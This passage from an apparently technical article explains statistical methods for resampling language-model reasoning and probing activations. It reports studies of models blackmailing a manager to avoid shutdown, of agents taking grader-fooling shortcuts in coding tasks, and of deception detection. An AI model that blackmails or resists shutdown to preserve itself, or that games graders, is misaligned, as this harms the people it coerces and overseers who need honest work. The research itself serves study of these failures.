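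The reference curve in that example came from 16 completions at each line break, and any change of at least 0.25 counted as a turning point. When the true probability stays at 50%, two samples of 16 will differ by that much about one time in five. Some of the turning points could therefore be noise, although this noise shouldn't favour one way of choosing branch points over another. The larger risk is that a researcher who uses forced answers to choose branch points will miss a good one, like the thirteenth sentence in the binary problem. The estimates at the chosen points will still be sound because they come from resampling.

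When a question has many possible answers, a model can move from mostly answering 12 to mostly answering 18 while its overall uncertainty stays the same. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the whole distribution of answers at each cut. Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, responses with similar uncertainty curves could move between answers in quite different ways. The paper also records when one answer's probability passes a threshold, such as 80%, and stays above it. Cuts after that point are unlikely to make good branch points.

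### How far the outcome probability can move

Let $Y$ be 1 if a finished response shows some behaviour and 0 if not, and let $p_t$ be the probability that $Y=1$ given the first $t$ tokens. Each sampled token raises or lowers this probability, but the average over all possible next tokens is exactly $p_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}] = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\le t})\, P(Y=1 \mid x_{\le t}, w) = p_t$$

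A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes it as a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

It follows that the total movement has a fixed size on average. Since the mean of $p_{t+1}$ is $p_t$, the expected squared step is $\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}^2 \mid x_{\le t}] - p_t^2$. When we add up these terms over a whole response of $N$ tokens, everything cancels except the two ends. At the end the outcome is known, so $p_N$ is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square:

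$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}[p_N^2] - p_0^2 = p_0 - p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

Take the doubtful request again, where the reply begins with "Sure", "Sorry" or "First", and suppose that the model complies half the time overall.

| First token | Probability | Compliance afterwards | Step from 0.50 | Squared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | 80% | +0.30 | 0.0900 |
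| Sorry | 0.3 | 10% | −0.40 | 0.1600 |
| First | 0.2 | 35% | −0.15 | 0.0225 |

The steps average zero when weighted by the token probabilities, and their squares average 0.0975. Over the whole response, the average squared steps must add up to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the first token accounts for 39% of the total and later tokens for the rest. The same calculation works for sentences or steps of any other length.

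The total is never more than 0.25, which limits how many large jumps responses can contain on average. A jump of 30 percentage points has a squared size of 0.09, so if a prompt produces the behaviour 50% of the time, its responses can average at most 2.8 such jumps. If the behaviour occurs 5% of the time, the total is 0.0475 and the limit falls to about one jump in every two responses. Balanced prompts are therefore a better starting point, because their responses can contain more large jumps.

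Economists use the same identity to test whether people update their beliefs rationally. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that the expected movement of a rational person's beliefs must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents. In both cases, a failed test suggests that the person or agent is updating badly. But the probability that a researcher estimates by resampling satisfies the identity by construction, so a failed test there means that something is wrong with the experiment.

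One possible cause is the choice of base path. The identity holds for responses that the model sampled with the same settings as the continuations, but not along the path that Bigelow and colleagues generate by always taking the top token. It also fails for responses that a researcher selected by their outcome. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 30% and one sentence settles whether it occurs. The squared step is then 0.49 in responses that show the behaviour and 0.09 in the others. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.21, as the identity requires. Someone who studied only the misbehaving responses would get 0.49, more than twice the average.

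### Telling a jump from sampling noise

Researchers estimate $p_t$ from $n$ continuations, and the estimate has variance $p_t(1-p_t)/n$. With 10 continuations and a probability near 0.5, the variance is about 0.025. The difference between two neighbouring estimates contains both errors, so noise adds about 0.05 to each estimated squared step. Over 144 sentences, the noise would add up to about 7.2, while the true total is at most 0.25. Even 100 continuations per sentence would leave about 0.72 of noise if the probability stayed near 0.5 throughout.

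A researcher can subtract the expected noise. When the samples at the two points are independent, this corrected squared step is right on average:

$$(\hat p_{t+1}-\hat p_t)^2 - \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{n-1} - \frac{\hat p_{t+1}(1-\hat p_{t+1})}{n-1}$$

Averaged over many sampled base paths, the corrected steps should add up to $p_0(1-p_0)$, which gives a useful check on the whole procedure.

Noise also leaves a recognisable pattern. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* points out that consecutive changes share the error in one estimate, with opposite signs. An estimate that is too high by chance therefore creates a jump up followed at once by a jump down, so a change that persists over several sentences is more credible than a single spike.

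Other summaries of movement have the same weakness. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count how often the leading answer changes along a response. If two answers are tied at 50%, which one leads in each new sample is random, so the leader will appear to change at about half of the steps.

An example from Kortukov and colleagues shows how much the number of continuations matters. They compared two responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, to the same request, one beginning "Okay, so I need to" and the other "Alright, so I need to". After the first sentence, the estimated probability that the model would comply was 70% for the "Okay" response and 40% for the "Alright" response.

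The paper's main text gives 10 continuations per sentence. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10}} \approx 0.21$$

The gap of 0.30 is only 1.4 times the standard error, so it could easily be chance. However, an appendix to the same paper lists 30 continuations for this model. With 30, the standard error is about 0.12 and the gap is 2.4 times that, which would ordinarily count as significant. But the example comes from a large collection of responses and is used to illustrate a point, so the usual standard is too lenient. This pair of openings is therefore weak evidence that small differences in wording can have large effects, though that claim may well be right.

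A better test would fix both openings in advance and sample enough new continuations from each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many continuations per opening:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a 70% outcome rate from a 40% rate takes about 40 samples from each branch. The number rises quickly for smaller differences. It also rises if the researcher tests every sentence in a response while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

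| True difference | Continuations per arm, one planned test | Continuations per arm, 144 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 70% against 40% | 40 | 100 |
| 60% against 40% | 95 | 235 |
| 55% against 45% | 390 | 970 |
| 52.5% against 47.5% | 1,560 | 3,900 |

Searching for the largest jump makes the problem worse. Suppose the true probability stays at 50% through 144 sentences. With 10 continuations per sentence, the largest apparent jump will typically be about 60 percentage points, and with 100 it will still be about 19 points. A sensible plan is to search the whole response using few continuations per sentence, pick the few most promising places, and then estimate their effects using only new continuations, because the researcher chose those places for their extreme results in the search.

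Even an efficient search takes substantial computing power. Kortukov and colleagues needed between 4 and 40 hours on up to four data-centre GPUs to resample one set of 100 prompts on one model. They then trained probes to predict the outcome probability directly from activations.

### Sentences that precede blackmail

In a well-known safety test, a model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that a manager plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their written reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the threat.

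Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences contribute to blackmail. They collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts for every sentence. Another language model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

With the importance formula from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence scored about equally. Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were replacing the removed content. If a researcher removes a sentence about survival, the model may write a similar one a few lines later. They therefore measured each sentence's "resilience" by resampling from its position and finding the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds until no match is close enough.

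They then recalculated importance from only those rollouts in which the idea never came back at any later position $j$:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 for importance on the new measure, lower than sentences that formed a plan. Macar and colleagues concluded that the models' statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes.

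These KL values are hard to interpret, because an estimated KL divergence is biased upwards. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and the measure counts every mismatch as a difference. For small mismatches, it is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_a(\hat P_a-\hat Q_a)^2/P_a$. With $n$ samples on each side, the expected squared mismatch for category $a$ is $2P_a(1-P_a)/n$. Over $k$ categories, two identical distributions therefore give an average of

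$$\sum_a \frac{1-P_a}{n} = \frac{k-1}{n}$$

With six categories and 100 rollouts per side, the bias is 0.05, far more than the KL divergences of 0.001 to 0.003 that Macar and colleagues report. Their figures are too small to be ordinary estimates from about 100 rollouts spread over all six categories. Perhaps nearly all the rollouts at these sentences ended in blackmail with or without the sentence, which would put both distributions in one category and leave little difference to measure. Or the researchers may have pooled many sentences before calculating the divergence. A few thousand rollouts per side would reduce the bias to this level, but the paper doesn't describe any pooling. It also doesn't give a rule for categories that are missing from one side, which can make the KL divergence infinite. If the reported values are accurate, they correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points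 around an even split.

The ranking of sentence types has a related problem. With $n_1$ rollouts on one side and $n_2$ on the other, the bias becomes $\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$, so it grows as the filter removes more rollouts. Plans are harder to remove than ideas about self-preservation and leave fewer usable rollouts, so bias alone could make plans look more important.

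In the maths study, the bias works against the main result, which is that plans scored higher than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampled calculations usually came out much the same as the originals, so fewer of those rollouts passed their filter and the bias should have been larger for calculations. However, they warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten resampled sentences differ from the original.

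The upward bias in KL divergence can be corrected by shuffling the outcomes between the two sides many times, recalculating the divergence each time, and subtracting the average from the original estimate. For outcomes with two values, a plain difference in percentages avoids this bias. Entropy estimates are biased downwards, by about $(k-1)/2n$. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) estimates entropy from 16 continuations per prefix and acknowledges the bias, but treats the estimates as good enough for comparing trends. However, the bias is larger when many answers are still possible, so it can make a fall in uncertainty look smaller than it was.

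Filtering on later text can also bias the comparison. The original importance measure compares sentences that the model sampled at the branch point, so chance decides which rollouts go into which group. The new measure also depends on everything the model writes afterwards. A rollout that turns towards accepting the shutdown will contain no blackmail plan, whatever caused the turn. If a researcher keeps only rollouts without such a plan, blackmail will be rarer among them even if the original planning sentence had no effect.

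The best evidence on self-preservation comes from a separate test, which doesn't rely on KL divergence or on filtering the later text. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences about survival into the reasoning, and the blackmail rate barely changed. But all the original responses ended in blackmail, so at many points the rate may have had little room to rise.

The researchers call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a part. The shutdown emails are in the prompt, so an internal feature related to survival could be active in every rollout, and resampling would not reveal its effect.

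### Inserted text and text the model could have written

Before resampling became common, researchers usually tested a chain of reasoning by inserting a sentence they had written. Macar and colleagues compared this with on-policy replacements. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

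The off-policy sentences had little effect on the final decision, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text immediately afterwards, and includes results from a separate test on maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
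| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, off-policy sentences had no effect at least about twice as often as on-policy ones. The pattern reversed in maths, where handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

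Handwritten and resampled sentences differ in more than plausibility. A handwritten expression of doubt might be "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which would fit almost anywhere. A resampled one might be "However, that's speculative", written just after the model has proposed a particular scheme. The resampled sentence may have more effect because it clearly refers to that scheme. In another test, an AI agent used token probabilities to compose more likely insertions, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences, so high probability alone is evidently not enough.

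On-policy text is better than handwritten text for explaining a model's ordinary behaviour, because the model could have taken either path. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same kind of sentence. In the blackmail scenario, a researcher who had tried only handwritten doubts might have concluded that doubt doesn't affect the decision.

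## Comparing activations between continuations of the same text

At a good branch point, some continuations of the same text end in the behaviour of interest and others don't. A researcher can record activations from both groups and look for a feature that is consistently higher in one, which would make it a candidate cause.

### The matched design

1. Fix a prefix and sample many continuations from it. Repeat this for many prefixes, so that each gives one block.
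2. Label the outcome of every continuation, and set aside the blocks in which all outcomes are the same.
3. Choose a window after the fork, such as the first 50 new tokens, and record each continuation's activations there.
4. Subtract the block's average activation from each continuation's activation.
5. Fit a probe on some of the blocks and test it on the others.

For a single feature, no probe is necessary. Let $f_i$ be the feature's value in continuation $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the continuation shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Block $b$ has $n_{b1}$ continuations with the behaviour and $n_{b0}$ without it, and $\Delta_b$ is the difference between the two groups' average feature values. The within-block estimate is a weighted average of these differences:

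$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_b \omega_b\,\Delta_b}{\sum_b \omega_b}, \qquad \omega_b = \frac{n_{b1}\,n_{b0}}{n_{b1}+n_{b0}}$$

Large and balanced blocks get the most weight because their differences are the least noisy. A regression gives the same number if both the feature and the outcome are measured from their block averages. Writing $B(i)$ for the block that contains continuation $i$:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f_{B(i)})(y_i-\bar y_{B(i)})}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{B(i)})^2}$$

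It is easy to forget to centre the outcome as well as the feature. Suppose that within each block the feature is exactly 1 higher in runs with the behaviour, and that the behaviour occurs in 18 of 20 runs in one block and 2 of 20 in another. Centring only the feature, then subtracting its average over all runs without the behaviour from its average over all runs with it, gives 0.36, whereas the formula gives the correct difference of 1.

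A probe on whole activation vectors gives each continuation a score, and the usual summary of its accuracy is the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen run with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, compare only runs of the same task by the same model. If $A_b$ is the AUROC inside block $b$, their measure is

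$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_b n_{b1}\,n_{b0}\,A_b}{\sum_b n_{b1}\,n_{b0}}$$

Any score that is constant within each block gets exactly 0.5. This can be used to check the software, because a probe applied at the branch point should score 0.5 apart from rounding noise. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran an existing failure predictor before the agent had taken any action, it scored up to 0.72 across tasks and exactly 0.500 within them.

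### How pooling creates a false signal

Suppose an AI agent works on two programming tasks. In each run, it either solves the task honestly or takes a shortcut, such as writing the expected output directly to a file.

| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut runs | 18 | 2 |
| Honest runs | 2 | 18 |
| Feature value in every run | 2 | 1 |

The feature only distinguishes task A from task B. Inside each block, the difference between shortcut and honest runs is zero. But if a researcher pools all 40 runs, the feature looks like a good shortcut detector because shortcuts are more common in task A. It averages $(18\times2+2\times1)/20 = 1.9$ in shortcut runs and $(2\times2+18\times1)/20 = 1.1$ in honest ones, a difference of 0.8, and the AUROC is 0.90.

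The pooled AUROC is a mixture of two comparisons. If $\lambda$ is the share of shortcut–honest pairs in which both runs come from the same block, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, 72 of the 400 pairs come from the same block, so $\lambda$ is 18%. This share shrinks quickly as the number of blocks grows. In two of the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, each with runs of at least 500 tasks by one model, $\lambda$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled score was almost entirely a comparison between tasks.

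*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found that a probe meant to predict whether a response's final answer will be correct had mostly learned to recognise hard problems. Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that makes this prediction from the first four tokens of a response, using 256 responses from a small reasoning model to each of 128 maths problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when responses to all problems were pooled, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare, it was 0.496, about chance. Ranking each response by how often the model's other responses to the same problem were correct gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981, without using any information from the response itself.

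A probe trained on pooled data might miss a real difference within problems, so Bulut also trained one on activations after subtracting each problem's average. This second probe did slightly better than chance from about the 32nd token. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, and found very little signal in the first ten turns.

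The clearest positive result comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin gave logic questions to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe read the activations before the model had stated an answer. It ranked the correct response above an incorrect response to the same question in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. Similar tests on school maths problems and on another version of the model were inconclusive.

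| Study | Blocks with both outcomes | Where the probe read | Within-block AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, published probe | 22 maths problems | Token 4 | 0.496 |
| Bulut, centred activations | 22 maths problems | Token 32 | 0.556 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Qwen model | 174 coding tasks | Turns 1 to 10 | 0.509 on average |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Laguna model | 142 coding tasks | Turns 1 to 10 | 0.513 on average |
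| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | 43 logic questions | Up to token 48 | 0.740 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | 93 maths problems | Up to token 96 | 0.53 |
| Kirin, second version | 74 logic questions | Up to token 32 | 0.57 |

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also report a difference between right and wrong responses to the same problem. They sampled five responses to each of 50 problems, and 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong answers. In four models, the probe's error score was 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong responses. In a fifth, it was lower for wrong responses, but not significantly. However, the probe was applied to the last token of the finished reasoning, where the mistake may already be visible in the text.

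### Controls and the errors they catch

Even a within-block score can mislead, because a probe has thousands of inputs and usually only a few hundred examples. One safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis many times with the outcome labels shuffled inside each block, and count how often the score is at least as high as the real one. In the example with blocks A and B, shuffling labels across all 40 runs gives an AUROC of about 0.5, which makes the real 0.90 look impressive. Shuffling inside the blocks keeps the counts of 18 and 2, so every shuffle gives 0.90 again, which shows that the score reflects the difference between the blocks.

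For a probe tested on new blocks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for the typical spread of $A_{\text{within}}$ under this kind of shuffling:

$$\sigma_0 = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n_{b1}n_{b0}(n_{b1}+n_{b0}+1)/12}}{\sum_b n_{b1}n_{b0}}$$

Scores for individual blocks vary much more than their average does. Bulut fitted a separate probe to each of 22 problems and shuffled the labels 12 times at each of four positions. The average score over the problems stayed between 0.44 and 0.54, but the highest score for a single problem reached 0.76. A researcher who reports only the best block can therefore find an apparently strong signal in random labels.

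Testing a probe on held-out blocks shows whether it has merely memorised its training blocks. If continuations from one block appear in both training and test data, the probe can learn quirks of that block and seem to generalise. Kirin acknowledges that an earlier paper on the same model made this kind of mistake, with examples built from the same source item on both sides of the split. The layer should also be chosen without the test data. *Why2Speak* (2026) picks it using training data alone, because the best of many layers on the test data will look good partly by luck.

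Testing on held-out blocks is also demanding because one direction in activation space has to work across blocks, so a feature that matters in only a few situations can fail. Bulut's separate probes reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at the fourth token on three problems. In two of these, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones, which suggests the model was answering without working through the problem.

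Researchers can also test a classifier on a type of situation that was held out of its training. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, sampled honest and deceptive runs from the same starting states in five settings, including a card game and a used-car sale. They trained classifiers to find the sentences at which deception became much more likely, using four settings for training and the fifth for testing. Classifiers based on wording transferred poorly, while those based on changes in the model's attention did better.

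A text-only baseline tests whether a classifier can match the probe without seeing any activations. The classifier should have the same training and test blocks as the probe, and only the text up to the point where the activations were recorded. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cuts the text at that exact character. Researchers should also decide beforehand how far the probe must beat the baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) required a lead of 0.05. Their probe for wrong answers scored 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier with eleven simple text features, so its lead was statistically clear but smaller than required.

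Comparing an activation probe with a weak text classifier makes activations look more informative than they are. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, the probe scored 0.758 across questions and a classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.641, but a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same text scored 0.770. On the second set, a word-count classifier correctly ranked 75% of the pairs within questions, and the probe ranked 74%. Since the text determines the activations, no baseline can prove that information is absent from the text. A stricter control is to probe another model's activations on the same text.

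Text baselines don't show which part of the wording a probe depends on. To find out, a researcher looks for cases where an obvious surface marker occurs without the behaviour, or the behaviour without the marker. If most shortcut runs contain a certain command, the researcher checks honest runs that contain it and shortcut runs that don't. In Kirin's data, the marker was timing. The incorrect response stated an answer first in 185 of 237 pairs, and the probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. The probe seems to have detected that the model was about to answer quickly, which in this task usually meant answering wrongly.

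Errors in the labels matter too. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs labelled as shortcuts are really honest, and a fraction $\beta$ of those labelled honest are really shortcuts. If the mislabelled runs are otherwise typical of their true group, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(A_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

When 10% of the labels on each side are wrong, a true score of 0.65 falls to 0.62. Relabelling with a stronger judge, usually a more capable language model, can recover some of this loss. Systematic errors are worse, because if a judge relies on a surface marker, its labels will train the probe to find that marker. The text baseline can be just as sensitive to how responses are labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it stated instead of the last, the fine-tuned reader's score fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's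 rose slightly. Merrill and Srivastava avoided judges by building settings in which the rules determine the label. In their card game, for instance, a claim is deceptive if it doesn't match the cards the model played.

### Labelbox's search for shortcuts in Gemma 3 27B

Labelbox, a data-labelling company, applied most of these controls in an experiment on an agent that could cheat. It published its own account in June 2026 as *Where models change their minds* (Abdibayev, 2026). The immediate purpose was to choose a layer for a natural language autoencoder, a tool from Anthropic. A Transformer Circuits Thread post explains that the tool turns an activation into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Each autoencoder works on one layer and is expensive to train, so Labelbox wanted to know whether activations at any layer of Google's open model Gemma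 3 27B differed between shortcuts and honest work.

The tasks came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 331 command-line tasks whose automatic graders can be fooled. Labelbox replayed the start of a task in a fresh environment, sampled many continuations, and had a language model label each as legitimate, a shortcut, or failed or unclear. The replay reran the earlier commands and added some context to the prompt, so the continuations in a block started from similar but perhaps not identical conditions.

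Layer 61 showed the largest raw difference between shortcut and legitimate continuations of one task. But across eight tasks and 421 continuations, the labels depended heavily on the task, much as in the example with blocks A and B, and shuffled labels matched the best pooled scores. Abdibayev also compressed the layer-61 activations into about 650 readable concepts, such as "hardcode" and "bypass". A shortcut classifier built on these concepts did well on the full data but scored about 0.52 on held-out tasks.

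To find better branch points, Labelbox then sampled 50 continuations from each of 87 task states. About 70% of the states still produced only shortcuts or only legitimate solutions among the runs that the judge could classify. Different sampling settings didn't reliably help, but a stronger judge did. After Labelbox replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5, 29 of the 87 states had at least ten continuations of each kind. Some of these states had faulty prompts or graders. In 16 of 54 environments that Labelbox audited, an agent could get full marks without doing anything useful. After Labelbox filtered the states and reran the promising ones, 11 clean blocks remained, with 682 continuations and at least 20 of each kind per block.

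On these blocks, the probe's within-block AUROC was only about 0.56 to 0.60. This was higher than with shuffled labels but below the 0.65 that Abdibayev wanted from a useful detector, and no layer was clearly better than the others. By the spread formula, eleven blocks of 62 continuations, split evenly, give $\sigma_0 \approx 0.022$, so even 0.56 is 2.7 standard deviations above chance and probably more than noise. Label errors could hide a stronger signal, but to lower a true 0.65 to 0.60, they would have to affect about one in six of the runs with each label.

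After the audit of the graders, only one block showed a clear separation on its own, and in that block the probe beat the text-only baseline by an AUROC of 0.0003. This margin is effectively zero, because in a block with 31 runs of each kind, reversing one of the 961 pairs changes the AUROC by about 0.001. The block was also the best of several. For a single block of that size, $\sigma_0$ is about 0.074, so the best of 11 would typically reach an AUROC of 0.62 by chance.

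Labelbox also tried Anthropic's existing autoencoder for layer 41. A language model judge that read the autoencoder's descriptions could barely distinguish shortcuts from legitimate runs (AUROC 0.547), and it did about as well with descriptions taken from the wrong run. The same kind of judge scored 0.681 when it read the transcript itself.

Labelbox stopped agent runs at successive points and sampled new continuations from each point. After the agent's first command, both outcomes were usually still possible. After the agent had read and reacted to the terminal's first response, the outcome was much more predictable. In one task, the agent searched for a program called `htop` and found a copy in a debugging environment. With that search result in the context, the agent took a shortcut in 59% of continuations, compared with 4% before.

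To test whether this feedback caused the change, Labelbox edited the terminal's first response and left the files alone. One version reworded the response without changing its meaning. The other reversed what it implied, for example by making a failed command look successful. Reversing the response shifted the shortcut rate by about 29% on average, compared with about 12% for rewording it, and the difference was statistically reliable. The share of runs that passed the grader fell from about 85% with the real response to about 59% with the reversed one.

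If these averages ignore the direction of each shift, chance could explain most of the 12%. Two samples of 20 continuations from the same distribution, with a shortcut rate near 50%, differ by about 13 percentage points on average. This would fit Abdibayev's description of the rewording result as null. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the terminal output affects whether Gemma takes shortcuts, at least in these tasks. Like other experiments that only edit the text, it doesn't identify an internal feature that carries the effect.

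### Lining up positions in different texts

Continuations of the same prefix soon differ in wording and length. Forty tokens after the prefix, one may be in the middle of a command while another is still describing a plan. A difference in activations may then reflect how far each response has progressed, so researchers need a rule for choosing comparable positions.

The simplest rule is to count a fixed number of tokens or turns from the fork. It uses only information available at that point in the run, but some responses will already have ended. Bulut lost one of the 22 problems by token 512 because every wrong answer to it was shorter than that. One remedy is to follow the same long runs throughout. In 63,657 agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the within-task AUROC of predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after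 one turn to 0.598 after ten. Changes in which runs were included can't explain that rise. However, the result applies only to runs that last that long, and selecting them uses information from after the fork.

Measuring at a fixed fraction of each response, such as a quarter of the way through, reveals the response's final length, even though it seems fairer to responses of different lengths. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt an existing failure predictor, it scored 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of input. The final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the apparent advantage came from information that isn't available during the run. An early version of Kirin's maths test had a related flaw. It cut each response at the final answer or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so the cut depended on the outcome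 that the probe was supposed to predict.

A third option is to align continuations on an event, such as the last token before an agent's first command. The activations then come from the same stage of the task, but this excludes continuations that never reach the event. In Labelbox's setting, the agent's reaction to the first terminal response is an obvious choice. The branch point would have to come before that reaction, because most continuations sampled after it have the same outcome.

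Whichever rule a researcher chooses, the probe may simply have learned position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks for this by giving every activation from the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, then training a second probe to predict these labels. The second probe can do this only by using information about position, so how much better the real probe performs shows how much it gets from something else.

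Averaging activations over a whole response avoids having to choose a token position, but it can hide a real signal or create a false one. If a feature is high for only 10 tokens of a 1,000-token response, the average rises by only 1% as much. Suppose instead that a feature equals 1 for the first 50 tokens of every response and 0 afterwards. Its average is 0.5 over a shortcut that takes 100 tokens and 0.1 over an honest solution that takes 500. The average separates the two perfectly, but only because the responses have different lengths.

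An average also discards timing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned models on examples of gaming a reward, then tracked a probe's score in bins of 64 tokens. The score started high and declined in a Llama model, but rose towards the end in a Qwen model. Both patterns could have the same average over the whole response. These differences were between differently trained models and didn't come from random sampling, but averaging over each sampled continuation loses the same information.

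Labelbox averaged activations over the response, so its score of 0.56 to 0.60 may understate a brief signal or partly reflect response length. Averaging also mixes activations from before a shortcut with later ones that only reflect that it happened. Kirin dealt with this by using the longest window, among the lengths considered, in which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. It excluded the responses that had, and it chose the window without looking at any outcomes.

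## Telling features that lead to a decision from features that record it

Measuring every continuation at a comparable position doesn't show whether a feature led to a decision or resulted from it. Suppose one reply to a doubtful request begins with "Sorry" and another with "Sure". The model's earlier words are part of its input, so a refusal feature may be high in the first reply just because "Sorry" is there. The feature would differ reliably within the block, and shuffled labels wouldn't reproduce the difference. But it might only record which word was randomly drawn, and have no influence on the rest of the reply.

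A feature that records a decision will often predict the outcome better than one that leads to it, because the record comes later, when less remains undecided. A search for the feature that best predicts the outcome therefore tends to find features that record the decision. Neuroscientists have debated the same problem for about thirty years, and their experiments show which kinds of evidence help.

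### Choice probability in monkeys

In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports which of two directions it is drifting. Electrodes record neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where each neuron fires most for one direction of motion. In the hardest trials, the dots have no overall direction, and the monkey's answers vary. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues examined whether a neuron's firing on these trials correlates with the monkey's answer.

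The usual measure is choice probability. A researcher takes trials with the same stimulus and splits them by the monkey's choice. If $r^{+}$ is a neuron's firing on a random trial where the monkey chose its preferred direction, and $r^{-}$ its firing on a random trial with the other choice, then

$$\mathrm{CP} = P(r^{+} > r^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(r^{+} = r^{-})$$

Choice probability is the within-block AUROC from the matched design, with a neuron in place of a feature and a repeated stimulus in place of a prefix. It is usually only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. It averaged about 0.53 in the MT recordings that Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015) reanalysed in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*.

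At first, researchers took choice probability to measure how much noise in a neuron affects the decision. In *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996) simulated decisions that pool the responses of many neurons. Such models need neurons to share noise in order to reproduce the observed choice probabilities, because one neuron's private noise has little effect on a large pool. But a neuron that plays no part in the decision can also have a choice probability above chance if it shares noise with neurons that do.

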